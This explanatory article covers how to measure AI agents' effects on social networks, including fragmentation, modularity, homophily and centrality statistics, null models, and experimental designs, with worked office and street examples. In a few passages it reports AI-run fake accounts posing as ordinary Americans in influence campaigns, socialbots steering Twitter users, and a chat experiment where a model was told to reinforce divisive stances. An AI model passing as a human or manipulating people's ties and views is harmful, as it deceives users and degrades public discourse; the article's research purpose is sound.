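# How to Measure the Effect of AI Agents on the Structure of Social Networks

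## What does it mean for an AI agent to change a social network?

A social network is a set of people, called its members, and the relations between them. Sociologists use the term for villages and offices as well as apps. A tie is a recorded relation between two members, such as a follow, a reply, a friendship or a request for advice. Researchers can only study relations that somebody recorded, and two records of the same people can look quite different. For example, colleagues who never follow each other online may eat lunch together every day.

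Some ties have a direction. For example, Ana can follow Ben without Ben following Ana. Some have a weight, such as the number of messages two people exchange in a month. A path is a chain of ties from one member to another. A group is a set of members with many ties among themselves and few to anyone else. Fragmentation is the splitting of a network into groups with few or no ties between them. A hub is a member with far more ties than most.

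Hubs have high centrality, or a prominent position in the network, but a member can be prominent with very few ties. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a survey of research on mixed groups of people and machines, also lists betweenness, which is how often a member lies on the shortest paths between others. An employee who knows one person in sales and one in engineering has only two ties, but if nobody else links the two departments, everything that passes between them goes through that employee.

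### The same opinions in two different networks

Suppose Ana and Ben support a proposal to close their street to cars, and Chloe and Dan oppose it. Each of them talks about local affairs with exactly one of the other three. There are three ways to pair them off. If Ana talks with Ben and Chloe with Dan, every tie joins two people who agree. Homophily, the tendency of ties to join similar members more often than chance would, is then complete. Under either of the other pairings each supporter talks with an opponent, and there is no homophily at all. (Pairing at random would give, on average, a third of ties between people who agree.)

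A survey of opinions on the street would find two for the proposal and two against it under every pairing, so it could not detect a switch from one pairing to another. Ana would notice, though, because only some of the pairings put her in regular contact with someone who opposes the proposal.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment in which something close to this happened. Across 80 sessions, 711 people discussed contested political topics in small chat rooms. After each three-minute round, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one, and two people counted as tied while they shared a room. In some sessions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, suggested messages that took into account the views of the others in the room. Over four rounds of those sessions, the correlation between the opinions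 of people who shared a room fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. This trend differed significantly from the one in sessions without AI.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point in the experiment. People with AI suggestions did not change rooms significantly more often than people without them, but they differed in which rooms they moved to. Twelve minutes of chat between paid strangers creates only weak ties, and the 6.4% figure doesn't predict what would happen on Facebook. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that an AI system can change who talks to whom while opinions stay almost the same.

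Public debate about AI on social platforms is mostly about opinions. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether AI-assisted influence campaigns move public opinion as an open question. That question is fair, but it doesn't cover everything such campaigns do. In March, The Record (2026) reported on an Iran-linked Instagram operation whose fake personas built relationships with American users before bringing up politics. In the first stage of such a campaign, researchers could count new ties but would find hardly any persuasion to measure.

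### The AI participants of late 2026

An AI participant is an AI system that takes part in a social network as an account, assistant, companion or delegate. The kinds in use leave very different traces in the data.

The most visible agents are assistants that people call into public threads. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* describes a test on Threads, Meta's text-based network, in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. Users there can tag @meta.ai in a reply and the chatbot answers in public, much as Grok does on X. Threads users can also message the assistant privately (Fielding, 2026, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*). Those conversations do not appear in any public record.

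AI companions are private almost by definition. One example is EVA AI, a romantic chatbot service that, according to TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong*, has hired an "AI Companionship Therapist". A companion could well be some users' strongest tie, measured by number of messages, and only the company that runs it would know.

Covert accounts pass for people. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) reported that hundreds of AI agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The Iranian accounts posed as everyday Americans, and nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to a longer version of the report that ChinaTechNews published as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026).

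It is less clear how far those accounts ran themselves. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) covers what looks like the same campaign from Meta's side. It describes 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers in total, whose operators used AI to make some of the posts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that the company had not yet seen hostile actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. This affects how many AI participants are counted, because a person who posts AI-made memes under a false name is still a human member of the network, while an account that an agent runs from start to finish is an AI participant. A follower could not easily tell which of the two was behind a post.

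Agents that act for a user, such as Meta's Muse, which connects to a user's other apps, are even harder to find because they often have no account of their own. When an agent answers an email for a user, the record names the user as the sender. There are also platforms made up of agents, such as Moltbook, which *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) describes as an AI-agent-only social network.

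Feed ranking and friend recommendation also shape ties, and did so long before chatbots. *How AI is reshaping social structures* (2025), an essay from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), usefully distinguishes recommendation systems, which reorganise people's networks, from generative AI, which acts inside the relationships themselves. Hemmatian and colleagues similarly separate an AI that occupies a position, as a hub or as a broker between groups, from an "AI edge controller" that governs who connects to whom or who sees what. A workable test for an agent is whether the system writes or talks to anyone, in its own name or in a user's, which a ranking algorithm does not do.

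Some cases are hard to classify with this test. A photograph in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) shows guests at an event held by the dating app Known opening envelopes to learn whom its AI matchmaker had picked for them. The matchmaker is a recommender if it only computes pairs, but a participant if it also interviews and advises people. The two kinds of system are also hard to separate on large platforms. When a public chatbot reply reaches a million people, the ranking algorithm is partly responsible, so a study that attributes everything to the chatbot will overstate the chatbot's effect.

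### Three ways to alter a network

An AI agent adds a member to a social network with each account it opens, and a tie with each follow or reply that account attracts. These additions are the easiest change to record, provided that somebody can identify the account as an agent's.

An AI agent can also change the ties between people. The chat-room experiment is a clear example because GPT-4o was never a member of any room and so had no place in the network. It only suggested wording, which people sent or ignored, but they then sorted themselves differently.

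An agent can also change the routes by which information travels. Engadget reported that Meta has been testing "side chats" on WhatsApp, in which a member of a group asks Meta AI about the group's conversation and only that member sees the exchange. Without the feature, someone who had lost the thread might have asked the group, and the others would have seen the question and perhaps argued about the answer. With it, the group has the same members, but the others don't see the question. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes people who have chatbots draft their messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. The tie still joins two people, but their messages pass through a chatbot. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI that bridges separate clusters of people will speed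 up the spread of information while distorting and homogenising it.

Researchers most easily miss the changes between people. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues argue in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) that nobody can deduce the collective outcomes of a network of humans and machines from the behaviour of either alone. Part of their reason is that machines act differently from people, and people act differently toward machines. The mere presence of machines also changes how people treat one another, which can affect ties between two people.

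### Counting with the AI and without it

Mathematicians call a network a graph, and we need two graphs here. The full graph includes the AI participants and their ties. The human-only graph is the full graph with the AI participants and all their ties removed.

In the street example, Ana is paired with Ben and Chloe with Dan. Suppose all four start consulting an assistant. Later, each finds it so convenient that they stop talking to their neighbour. The table shows the network through both stages. A "piece" is a set of members connected by some path, and a member with no ties counts as a piece of one.

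| Stage | Members | Ties | Average ties per member | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Assistant joins: full graph | 5 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Assistant joins: human-only graph | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Neighbours stop talking: full graph | 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Neighbours stop talking: human-only graph | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When the assistant joins, the full graph goes from two pieces to one, but the ties between the neighbours don't change. Anyone who looked only at the number of pieces would wrongly conclude that the neighbours had become more connected to each other. The new path from Ana to Chloe runs through the assistant, so if the assistant keeps its conversations separate, nothing Ana tells it will reach Chloe. The drop from two pieces to one is a composition effect, which is a change in a network statistic that arises only because AI participants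 and their ties are counted.

A human-tie effect is a change in the ties between people caused by the presence of AI participants. The last two rows show one. By the end, none of the neighbours on the street talk to each other, but the full graph is still connected, and average ties per member have risen from 1.0 before the assistant arrived to 1.6. This gain of 0.6 is the sum of a composition effect of +1.6 (the full graph minus the human-only graph) and a human-tie effect of −1.0 (the human-only graph minus the network as it would have been with no assistant). Because the two effects have opposite signs, you can't see the human-tie effect from the total, though it is the one the neighbours would care about.

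In the example, we know what the street would have looked like without the assistant, but on a real platform nobody knows what the network would have looked like without AI. Deleting the AI accounts from today's data leaves the current human-only graph, which still reflects any ties between people that the AI has made or broken. So a researcher who can label the accounts can calculate a composition effect from a single snapshot, but measuring a human-tie effect always requires a comparison with people or places that had no AI, or less of it.

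Composition effects on real data could be large. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found extreme inequality of attention and few mutual ties on Moltbook compared with human communication networks. If accounts that behave this way made up a tenth of an ordinary network, its statistics might shift noticeably without any change in human friendships. Hilbert, in *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, describes agents that sort themselves by similarity when they choose their own ties, which would raise measured homophily even if human ties stayed the same.

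Composition effects can be meaningful. People who followed the fake Americans on Instagram could see their posts, and the full graph is the right one for studying who gets attention on a platform. But most of the practical questions are about what people get from other people. IFOW restates the sociologist Mark Granovetter's finding that opportunities often travel through weak ties, or acquaintances, more than through close-knit groups. For example, a former colleague might mention a vacancy. An AI assistant can provide some kinds of help, so a tie to one has some value, but it is a poor replacement for a neighbour who can drive someone to hospital. Contact with unfamiliar views also depends on ties. Huq and colleagues cite research in which segregated networks limit the exchange of information between groups and make it easier for misinformation and prejudice to spread.

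None of this establishes whether AI participants increase or reduce segregation. An AI participant could introduce people who would never have met, or help them stay in a conversation they would otherwise have left. The chat-room experiment found mixing rather than sorting, but the result depended on the AI's instructions. In another set of sessions, the same model was instructed to reinforce each user's own stance, even if it was divisive. Segregation in those sessions did not differ significantly from the sessions without AI, and the gap in opinion between rooms widened faster.

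Heavy use of the tool did not drive the mixing, either. About a quarter of the people in the sessions with the more considerate suggestions never sent one. Huq and colleagues found no significant link between how much a person used the AI and how much the set of people they spent time with changed. Anyone who had compared users with non-users within those sessions would probably have concluded that the AI had no effect.

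## How are fragmentation, centrality capture and homophily measured?

Researchers can't count the ties and pieces of a platform with millions of members by hand, so they rely on a few standard statistics. Most of these were developed before anyone had to decide whether a chatbot counts as a member. Each one reduces a whole network to a single number, so two quite different networks can get the same score.

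A small office can show how these measures behave. Suppose a sales team and an engineering team have four people each. Everyone talks with everyone else on their team, which makes six ties per team. Only two pairs talk across teams, Ines in sales with Omar in engineering and Jonas in sales with Petra in engineering, which brings the total to 14 ties. The company then installs an AI assistant, and all eight people consult it. Ines and Jonas start asking the assistant what engineering is doing, and their ties to Omar and Petra lapse. The human-only graph now has 12 ties, and the full graph, which includes the assistant, has 20.

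### Fragmentation

The simplest measure is the share of members in the largest component, where a component is what the street example called a piece:

share = members in the largest component / all members

Before the assistant arrives, the share is 8/8, or 100%. Afterwards it is 50% in the human-only graph and 100% in the full graph.

The size of the largest component is a poor early warning of fragmentation. If two ties join two groups of equal size, the largest component stays the same size when the first tie lapses, then halves when the second does. In big networks, its size also depends heavily on how many ties members have. Hou and Ji found that the largest component on Moltbook was about as big as the members' tie counts alone would produce.

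Researchers often also report the mean distance, which is the average number of ties on the shortest path between two members. Between people in the office, it starts at 1.64 and falls to 1.57 in the full graph, so the assistant seems to have brought people slightly closer together. In the human-only graph, the office has split in two, and 16 of the 28 pairs of people no longer have any path between them. The mean over the remaining 12 pairs is exactly 1, which wrongly suggests that the office is better connected than before. Mean distance can therefore mislead unless it is read alongside the share of pairs it leaves out.

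Modularity compares the ties inside groups with what chance would give. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it as

Q = sum over all groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here l is the number of ties inside a group, L is the number of ties in the whole network, and d is the sum of the group members' tie counts. The first term is the share of all ties that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected there if everyone kept the same number of ties but the ties joined people at random. Each office team contributes 6/14 − (14/28)², or about 0.18, so modularity is 0.36. Once the cross ties lapse, modularity in the human-only graph rises to 0.5, the maximum for two groups. For m equal and fully separate groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/m. A network of ten cliques (sets of people who are all tied to one another) can therefore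 score 0.9, but the higher score doesn't by itself mean that the network is more divided than the office.

We know who belongs to which team in the office, but on a platform researchers usually have an algorithm search for the division into groups with the highest modularity. This can go wrong even when the groups are obvious. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* describes a ring of 30 cliques with five members each, where a single tie joins each clique to the next. Treating every clique as its own group gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so the algorithm wrongly merges them. Roughly, modularity can miss a group with fewer than √(L/2) internal ties, where L is the number of ties in the whole network, and it can miss larger groups if they have more ties to the outside.

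This resolution limit depends on L, which counts ties anywhere in the network, including those of AI participants. A ring of 20 such cliques has 220 ties, and its modularity is higher when neighbouring cliques are kept apart. Adding a cluster of AI accounts with 30 ties among themselves and none to any person raises the total to 250. Merging two neighbouring cliques raises modularity once the total passes 242, so the algorithm will now report fewer and larger human groups, although no person has gained or lost a tie.

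Some versions of modularity have a setting that controls the size of the groups they look for. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that low settings merge small groups and high settings split large ones. In test networks with a wide spread of group sizes, no setting avoided both errors. Running the search on the human-only graph at least keeps the AI accounts' ties out of L.

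### Homophily

Homophily measures need a trait that the researcher already knows, such as team, party or gender. The E-I index subtracts internal ties (I), which join members of the same group, from external ties (E), which join members of different groups:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. The office starts at (2 − 12)/14, or −0.71, and reaches −1 in the human-only graph after the cross ties lapse.

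An index of zero usually doesn't mean "no preference", although people tend to read it that way. Suppose a tenth of a platform's members belong to a minority and everybody chooses ties at random. About 82% of ties will still join two members of the same group, mostly because majority members are likely to be paired with each other. The index will then be −0.64 even though there is no homophily.

The assortativity coefficient corrects for this. In the version that Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed, it is

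r = (S − C) / (1 − C)

where S is the share of ties that join members of the same group and C is the share that chance would give. To get C when ties have no direction, take each group's share of all tie ends, square it, and add up the squares. In the office S is 12/14 and C is 0.5, which gives 0.71. A value of 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. As *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains, r is just modularity divided by the highest value it could take for those groups, in this case 0.36/0.5. For scale, Newman calculated 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study.

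Newman also estimates the error in r by removing each tie in turn, recalculating r, and adding up the squared deviations from the original value to get the variance. In the office, removing either of the cross ties moves r from 0.71 to 0.85, and the standard error is about 0.20, so the coefficient is very rough for a network this small. The method also treats ties as independent, which is doubtful for friendships.

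The assortativity coefficient, r, can understate homophily when one group is small. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, generated networks in which every member had the same preference for their own group, and varied only the group sizes. With a strong preference, r fell from 0.6 towards 0 as the minority shrank. Their adjusted coefficient divides each entry in the table of who is tied to whom by the sizes of the two groups involved, then applies the usual formula. In a network from the code-sharing site GitHub, where 6% of members were women, the ordinary coefficient for gender was 0.04 and the adjusted one was about 0.15. Among computer science co-authors, the ordinary coefficient rose between 1980 and 2010 as the share of women nearly doubled, but the adjusted coefficient stayed at around 0.15.

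I don't think this makes the ordinary coefficient wrong, exactly.

The ordinary coefficient, r, describes the ties that exist, and under a fixed preference a tiny minority has most of its ties outside the group. *The structure and function of complex networks* treats the small contribution of small communities to r as a merit. The version adjusted for group size is closer to a measure of preference. If AI accounts are the minority and their share of a platform doubles, the ordinary coefficient for mixing between AI accounts and people can rise even if nobody's preferences change.

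Both versions also hide asymmetry. Karimi and Oliveira show that if a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority prefers the minority just as strongly, r can be exactly zero. It helps to calculate a separate figure for each group, as the sociologist James Coleman's index does. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, give it as

inbreeding homophily = (H − w) / (1 − w)

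where H is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group and w is the group's share of the population. Their illustration is a group with 95% of the population and another with 5%, each with 96% of its friendships inside the group. H is the same for both, but the index is 0.20 for the large group and 0.96 for the small one. In one American high school, where 51% of students were white and 85% of white students' friendships were with other white students, it was 0.69.

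Each office team scores 0.71 on this formula. The true chance level is slightly lower than w because nobody can be their own friend, and only three of each person's seven colleagues are teammates. *Coleman's Homophily Index*, a documentation page for the Python package netseg, uses this exact level of 3/7, which would give a score of 0.75. The difference disappears in large networks, but w is still the right chance level only if the groups are equally sociable. Currarini and colleagues found that students in small minorities had about six friends each, while students in large majorities had more than eight. They also show that homophily can come from biases in whom people meet as well as in whom they prefer. An AI matchmaker could change whom people meet without changing their preferences, and the index would not show which of the two had changed.

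*Measuring Segregation in Social Networks* reviews the existing indexes by the properties each one satisfies. With any index, the researcher still has to decide which group the office assistant belongs to. The full graph has an E-I index of −0.20 if the assistant counts as a third type of member and −0.60 if it counts as part of sales. Homophily between people is better measured on the human-only graph, which excludes the assistant.

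### Centrality

Centrality capture has no standard formula. Researchers calculate every member's centrality and then check who holds the top positions, so they need to know which members are AI.

In-degree is the number of ties that point at a member, and the in-degree share is

in-degree share = ties pointing at the member / all ties, counted by direction

If every office tie runs both ways, the assistant receives 8 of the 40 ties, or 20%. Before it arrived, nobody received more than 4 of 28 (14%). The measure is simple, but it is easy to inflate because fake followers count as much as real ones. Unless the researcher weights the ties, it also counts a question asked once a year the same as an hourly conversation.

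The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, summarises how unequally the incoming ties are spread:

G = sum of |x − y| over all ordered pairs of members / (2 × n² × mean)

Here x and y are the two members' in-degrees and n is the number of members. The coefficient is 0 when everyone receives the same number of ties and approaches 1 when one member of a large network receives them all. In the office it rises from 0.07 to only 0.09 in the full graph, because eight of the nine members receive the same number of ties. The coefficient also doesn't depend on which members receive the ties, so it would stay the same even in the clearest possible case of capture, where an assistant takes over the exact position of a popular colleague.

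Betweenness does better here. For each pair of other members, take the fraction of their shortest paths that run through the member in question, then add up the fractions:

betweenness of v = sum over pairs of (shortest paths through v / all shortest paths)

Before the assistant is added, the four brokers, Ines, Jonas, Omar and Petra, each score 4.5 out of a possible 21. Afterwards, all eight people score zero and the assistant is the only broker, lying on every shortest path for 16 of the 28 pairs of people.

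As on the street, though, those paths carry no information if the assistant keeps its conversations separate. Betweenness also assumes that information takes the shortest route, but gossip, for example, often doesn't.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a member more credit for ties from members who are themselves prominent:

PR(v) = (1 − c)/n + c × sum over members u with a tie to v of [ PR(u)/k(u) ]

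In this formula, k(u) is the number of ties that u sends out, and c is usually 0.85. The score is the share of time a random walker would spend at v if it followed a random outgoing tie 85% of the time and jumped to a random member otherwise. The office assistant scores 0.19 and each person scores 0.10, whereas the four brokers each scored 0.14 before it joined. Part of the brokers' loss is a composition effect, because the scores always add up to 1 and any new member with a positive score reduces the total left for existing members. A cluster of AI accounts can also raise its members' scores by following one another.

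Freeman centralisation, named after the sociologist Linton Freeman, describes the whole network. It adds up how far every member falls short of the most central one, and divides by the largest total possible in a network of that size:

centralisation = sum of (highest centrality − each member's centrality) / largest possible sum

The largest possible sum is (n − 1)(n − 2) when centrality is measured by tie counts, and it occurs when one member is tied to everyone and there are no other ties. The office's centralisation rises from 0.10 to 0.57 in the full graph. If the company buys a second assistant and everyone consults that one too, centralisation falls to 0.33, even though the assistants' share of tie ends rises from 20% to 29%. Centralisation measures dominance by one member, so it can miss dominance by several AI systems.

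The table collects the office's scores, with the assistant as a third type of member in the full graph.

| Measure | Before the assistant | After: human-only graph | After: full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in largest component | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean distance between people | 1.64 | 1.00 (connected pairs only) | 1.57 |
| Modularity | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| E-I index | −0.71 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
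| Assortativity | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Highest in-degree share | 14% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Gini coefficient of in-degree | 0.07 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Highest betweenness, as share of pairs | 21% | 0% | 57% |
| Highest PageRank | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Freeman centralisation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 |

On modularity, the E-I index and assortativity, the two graphs move in opposite directions, as the number of pieces did on the street.

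### Null models

A modularity of 0.36 might be a lot or a little, depending on what chance would produce in a similar network. A null model answers this by brute force. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Calculate the statistic on the real network.
2. Pick two ties at random, say Ines–Omar and Jonas–Petra, and swap their ends to make Ines–Petra and Jonas–Omar. Skip any swap that would tie someone to themselves or duplicate a tie. Everyone keeps the same number of ties.
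3. Keep swapping until the original pattern is gone.
4. If an algorithm found the groups in the real network, run it again on the shuffled one. Then calculate the statistic.
5. Repeat the whole thing a few hundred times, and note the mean and standard deviation of the results.
6. Subtract that mean from the real value and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score.

A simpler null model keeps only the number of ties and places them at random among all possible pairs. For the office, an exact calculation gives an average of 6 of the 14 ties inside the teams, with a standard deviation of 1.33. The real office has 12, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of getting all 12 by chance is about 1 in 330,000.

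That calculation assumes we knew the teams in advance. There are 35 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so if an algorithm searched for the cleanest division, the probability of finding one this clean would be about 35 times higher, or roughly 1 in 10,000. That is still tiny, but the number of possible divisions grows very quickly with the size of the network.

This is why random networks can look modular. Guimerà and colleagues consider a network of 200 members in which each pair has a 2% chance of a tie. A typical division into seven groups would put about 8 ties inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that some happen to put densely tied members together, and the best one has about 36 ties inside each group and a modularity of about 0.5. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual sign of real groups, but warn that a modularity value means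 nothing without a random network to compare it with.

Sparse networks are the worst affected. Guimerà and colleagues calculated that modularity in large random networks is proportional to the average number of ties per member raised to the power −2/3, so halving everyone's ties raises the chance level by a factor of about 1.6. If an AI companion led people to drop friends in no particular pattern, the modularity of the human-only graph would rise, and an analyst who ignored the change in chance level would wrongly conclude that society had split into camps.

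Polarisation scores have the same problem. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight of them, including modularity and the E-I index, and all eight were high for random networks about as sparse as typical real ones. One popular score, random walk controversy, estimates how likely a random walker is to stay on one side of a divided network. A Twitter network about a British election debate scored 0.57, but shuffled versions that kept each person's number of ties still averaged 0.27. A Finnish network about trans law scored 0.68, while its shuffled versions averaged 0.74 because walkers got stuck at hubs. A public chatbot that thousands of people address is also a hub, so its arrival could change this score even if people's ties to each other stayed the same.

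Salloum and colleagues' fix is to subtract the average score of the shuffled networks:

normalised score = real score − mean score of the shuffled networks

A second version also divides by the standard deviation, as in step 6. Salloum and colleagues tested the first version on 203 Twitter networks that researchers had labelled as polarised or not, mostly by reading samples of the tweets. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores' ability to tell the two kinds apart improved by 38% to 220%. After normalisation the choice of score mattered much less, and the simple E-I index was among the best. The labels are judgements about content and don't settle whether a network is polarised, but an improvement across all eight scores is hard to dismiss. Normalised scores are harder to interpret, so Salloum and colleagues suggest reporting the raw score beside its expected value when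 interpretation matters, which seems like good practice in general.

The choice of what to keep fixed in a shuffle matters when the network includes AI participants. A shuffle that preserves each participant's tie count gives the assistant eight ties in every shuffled office, so it can't show whether eight is unusually many. It can still test whether the pattern of who is tied to whom is unusual given those counts.

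### When friends of friends look like a preference

Even a high z-score does not prove that people prefer others like themselves. People often meet through a mutual friend, which turns two ties into a triangle (triadic closure). Enough triangles in one part of a network look just like a group.

*Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (Peixoto, 2021) shows that closing triangles can create the appearance of groups in a random network. Peixoto started with a random network of 100 members and 94 ties, which had no groups by construction. He then closed triangles at random, tying each pair of a member's neighbours with a probability of 0.8. A standard statistical method for finding groups, designed to ignore random fluctuations, then found five. Repeating the process would produce groups with different people in them.

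Peixoto's own method fits a model in which some ties come first and others only close triangles, then selects the explanation that describes the network with the least information. On the artificial network, it correctly found a single group. On a real network of students who cooperated on homework, the standard method found nine groups, while the new one found one group and many triangles. The new method still found multiple groups in other networks. Among high school friends, it cut 26 groups to 9, most of which matched school grades. For American college football, it kept all 11 groups, which correspond closely to the conferences in which teams play. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how ties form, so they are best taken as the more economical explanation of each network.

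Triadic closure can also magnify a real preference for one's own group. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models people who find candidates for new ties either at random or through existing contacts, and who are somewhat more likely to accept candidates from their own group. If two groups are the same size and 80% of everyone's ties are within their own group, a friend of a friend belongs to your group with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% for a random stranger. So a person who accepts every introduction still meets mostly people from their own group, and adding a mild preference for that group compounds the effect over time.

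Asikainen and colleagues fitted the model to real data and found that amplification of this kind could account for up to about 60% of the measured homophily among political blogs and in the largest of 100 university Facebook networks. This upper estimate assumes that all new ties come from closing triangles. Under some conditions, a network that has become segregated in the model stays segregated after the preference weakens. If the same holds outside the model, switching off an AI that had sorted people might not reverse the sorting.

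An assistant that introduces its users to friends of friends could raise modularity and assortativity even if it was not instructed to favor similar people. To determine what the assistant did, a researcher would therefore also need to count triangles and, ideally, know the order in which ties formed.

### The choice of tie

All these formulas start from a list of ties, and the researcher decides what counts as a tie. Suppose the office's original 14 ties record who follows whom on the company's chat system. The E-I index is −0.71, so the eight people look strongly homophilous. Now suppose the two teams are arguing about a late product, and the researcher instead counts pairs who reply to each other in the same week. There are 3 such pairs within the teams and 11 across them, which gives an index of +0.57, so the same people look strongly mixed.

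Salloum and colleagues hold that polarisation scores only suit networks whose ties signal something positive, such as friendship or endorsement, so they used retweets. Replies are less suitable because they can express disagreement. They also point to evidence that combining unrelated topics into one network lowers the scores, even when each topic is polarised on its own.

The choice of what counts as a tie can decide whether an AI participant appears in the network at all. People on Threads can tag @meta.ai every day without following it, so the chatbot could be the largest hub in a network of mentions but might be an ordinary account in a network of follows. Counting replies would add a tie from the chatbot to everyone it answered. The direction of ties also matters. In the office example, if the researcher counts people's questions to the assistant but not its answers, the assistant's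 in-degree share rises from 20% to 25% without any change in behavior.

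## How can a change in the network be traced to the AI?

In 2011, three researchers at the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation (PacSocial), a small San Francisco company, used bots to try to get people on Twitter to follow each other. They watched nine groups of 300 users for 33 days, then released one bot into each group for 21 days. The bots introduced users to each other, typically with a message telling one user to check out another. New follows between people rose from 626 to 901 a day, an increase of about 43%, according to Communications of the ACM's *Researchers Use Social Bots To Expand Twitter Networks and Influence People*.

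These were ties between people, so the increase is not a composition effect. It would be a human-tie effect if the bots caused it, as the company's own researchers thought. *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, reports that one bot more than tripled the normal rate of new connections. If that bot's group started out about as active as the others, the remaining eight groups grew by less than 25% on average, and much of the headline increase came from a single group.

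In *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013) re-examined the company's data to see what had happened before each new tie. Their counts are on a completely different scale, with 5.49 new ties a day before the bots and 7.62 with them, summed over all nine groups. Neither source explains the difference in scale, so it is safest to compare figures only within the same source.

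They first set aside ties between people who had already interacted directly. For the rest, they looked for a bot or another targeted user who had recommended or otherwise linked the two people beforehand.

| What came before the new tie | Ties a day without bots | Ties a day with bots | Share with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person only | 1.49 | 1.81 | 36.9% |
| A bot only | 0 | 0.33 | 6.8% |
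| A bot and another person | 0 | 0.29 | 5.8% |
| Nothing visible | 1.88 | 2.48 | 50.5% |
| All | 3.36 | 4.91 | 100% |

The total rose by 1.55 ties a day. Even if the bots are credited with every tie that followed one of their recommendations, they account for only 0.62 of those ties, or 40% of the increase. Ties with no visible cause rose by almost as much. Mitter and colleagues found no evidence that the bots caused the increase. The bots stayed active after the 21 days. Over a longer period, the share of new ties with a bot somewhere in their history rose to 23%, although people were by then forming fewer ties overall.

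This doesn't show that the bots failed, either. A bot that livened up a group might have led two people to notice each other without recommending one to the other. But some of the people a bot introduced would have met anyway. We can't determine the bots' effect by looking at what preceded each tie, because that doesn't show how many ties would have formed in those 21 days without bots.

PacSocial used the first 33 days to estimate that number, which only works if nothing else changed. But Twitter might have adjusted its own recommendations, or some event might have got people talking. The test didn't include similar groups that were watched over the same 54 days but never received a bot.

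Suppose there had been nine such groups, and that new follows in them had risen from 626 to 800 a day over the same period. The calculation would then be

effect = (901 − 626) − (800 − 626) = 101

so the bots would account for 101 of the 275 extra follows. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the bots. If the company had put its bots into the groups that were already growing fastest, the assumption would fail. Choosing the groups at random makes it much safer.

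### Why randomising users is not enough

The usual experiment on an online platform gives a new feature to a random sample of users and compares them with everyone else. This works only if one user's treatment does not affect another user's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) explains that it makes the usual methods give biased estimates.

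Interference is unavoidable when studying ties, because every tie belongs to two people. Suppose a platform tests an AI assistant, and a friendship has an 80% chance of surviving the year if neither friend has the assistant, 70% if one has it and 40% if both do. Giving it to everyone would then cut the survival rate by 40 percentage points.

Now suppose the platform gives the assistant to a random 10% of users. Nine-tenths of their friends don't have it, so their friendships survive at a rate of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40, or 67%. For users without the assistant, the rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70, or 79%. The experiment finds a loss of 12 points instead of 40. In general, if a share p of users has the assistant,

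measured effect = p × (both − one) + (1 − p) × (one − neither)

where each word stands for the survival rate when that many of the two friends have it. With an even split, the measured effect is 20 points, exactly half the true one. That holds whatever the three rates are, because the mixed friendships count equally on both sides and cancel out. At 90% it is 28 points. The simulations in *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) point the same way, in that comparing treated with untreated users never gave the true effect at any group size.

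One remedy is to keep the randomised users but compare pairs. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference with dyadic data in randomized experiments*, compare pairs in which both users have the feature with pairs in which neither has it, and weight each pair by how likely that combination was. They prove that user-level estimates of the kind above are reliably unbiased only under an even, independent split, and only if the analyst counts each interaction from both ends. (In the example, this doubles the 20 points to the correct 40.)

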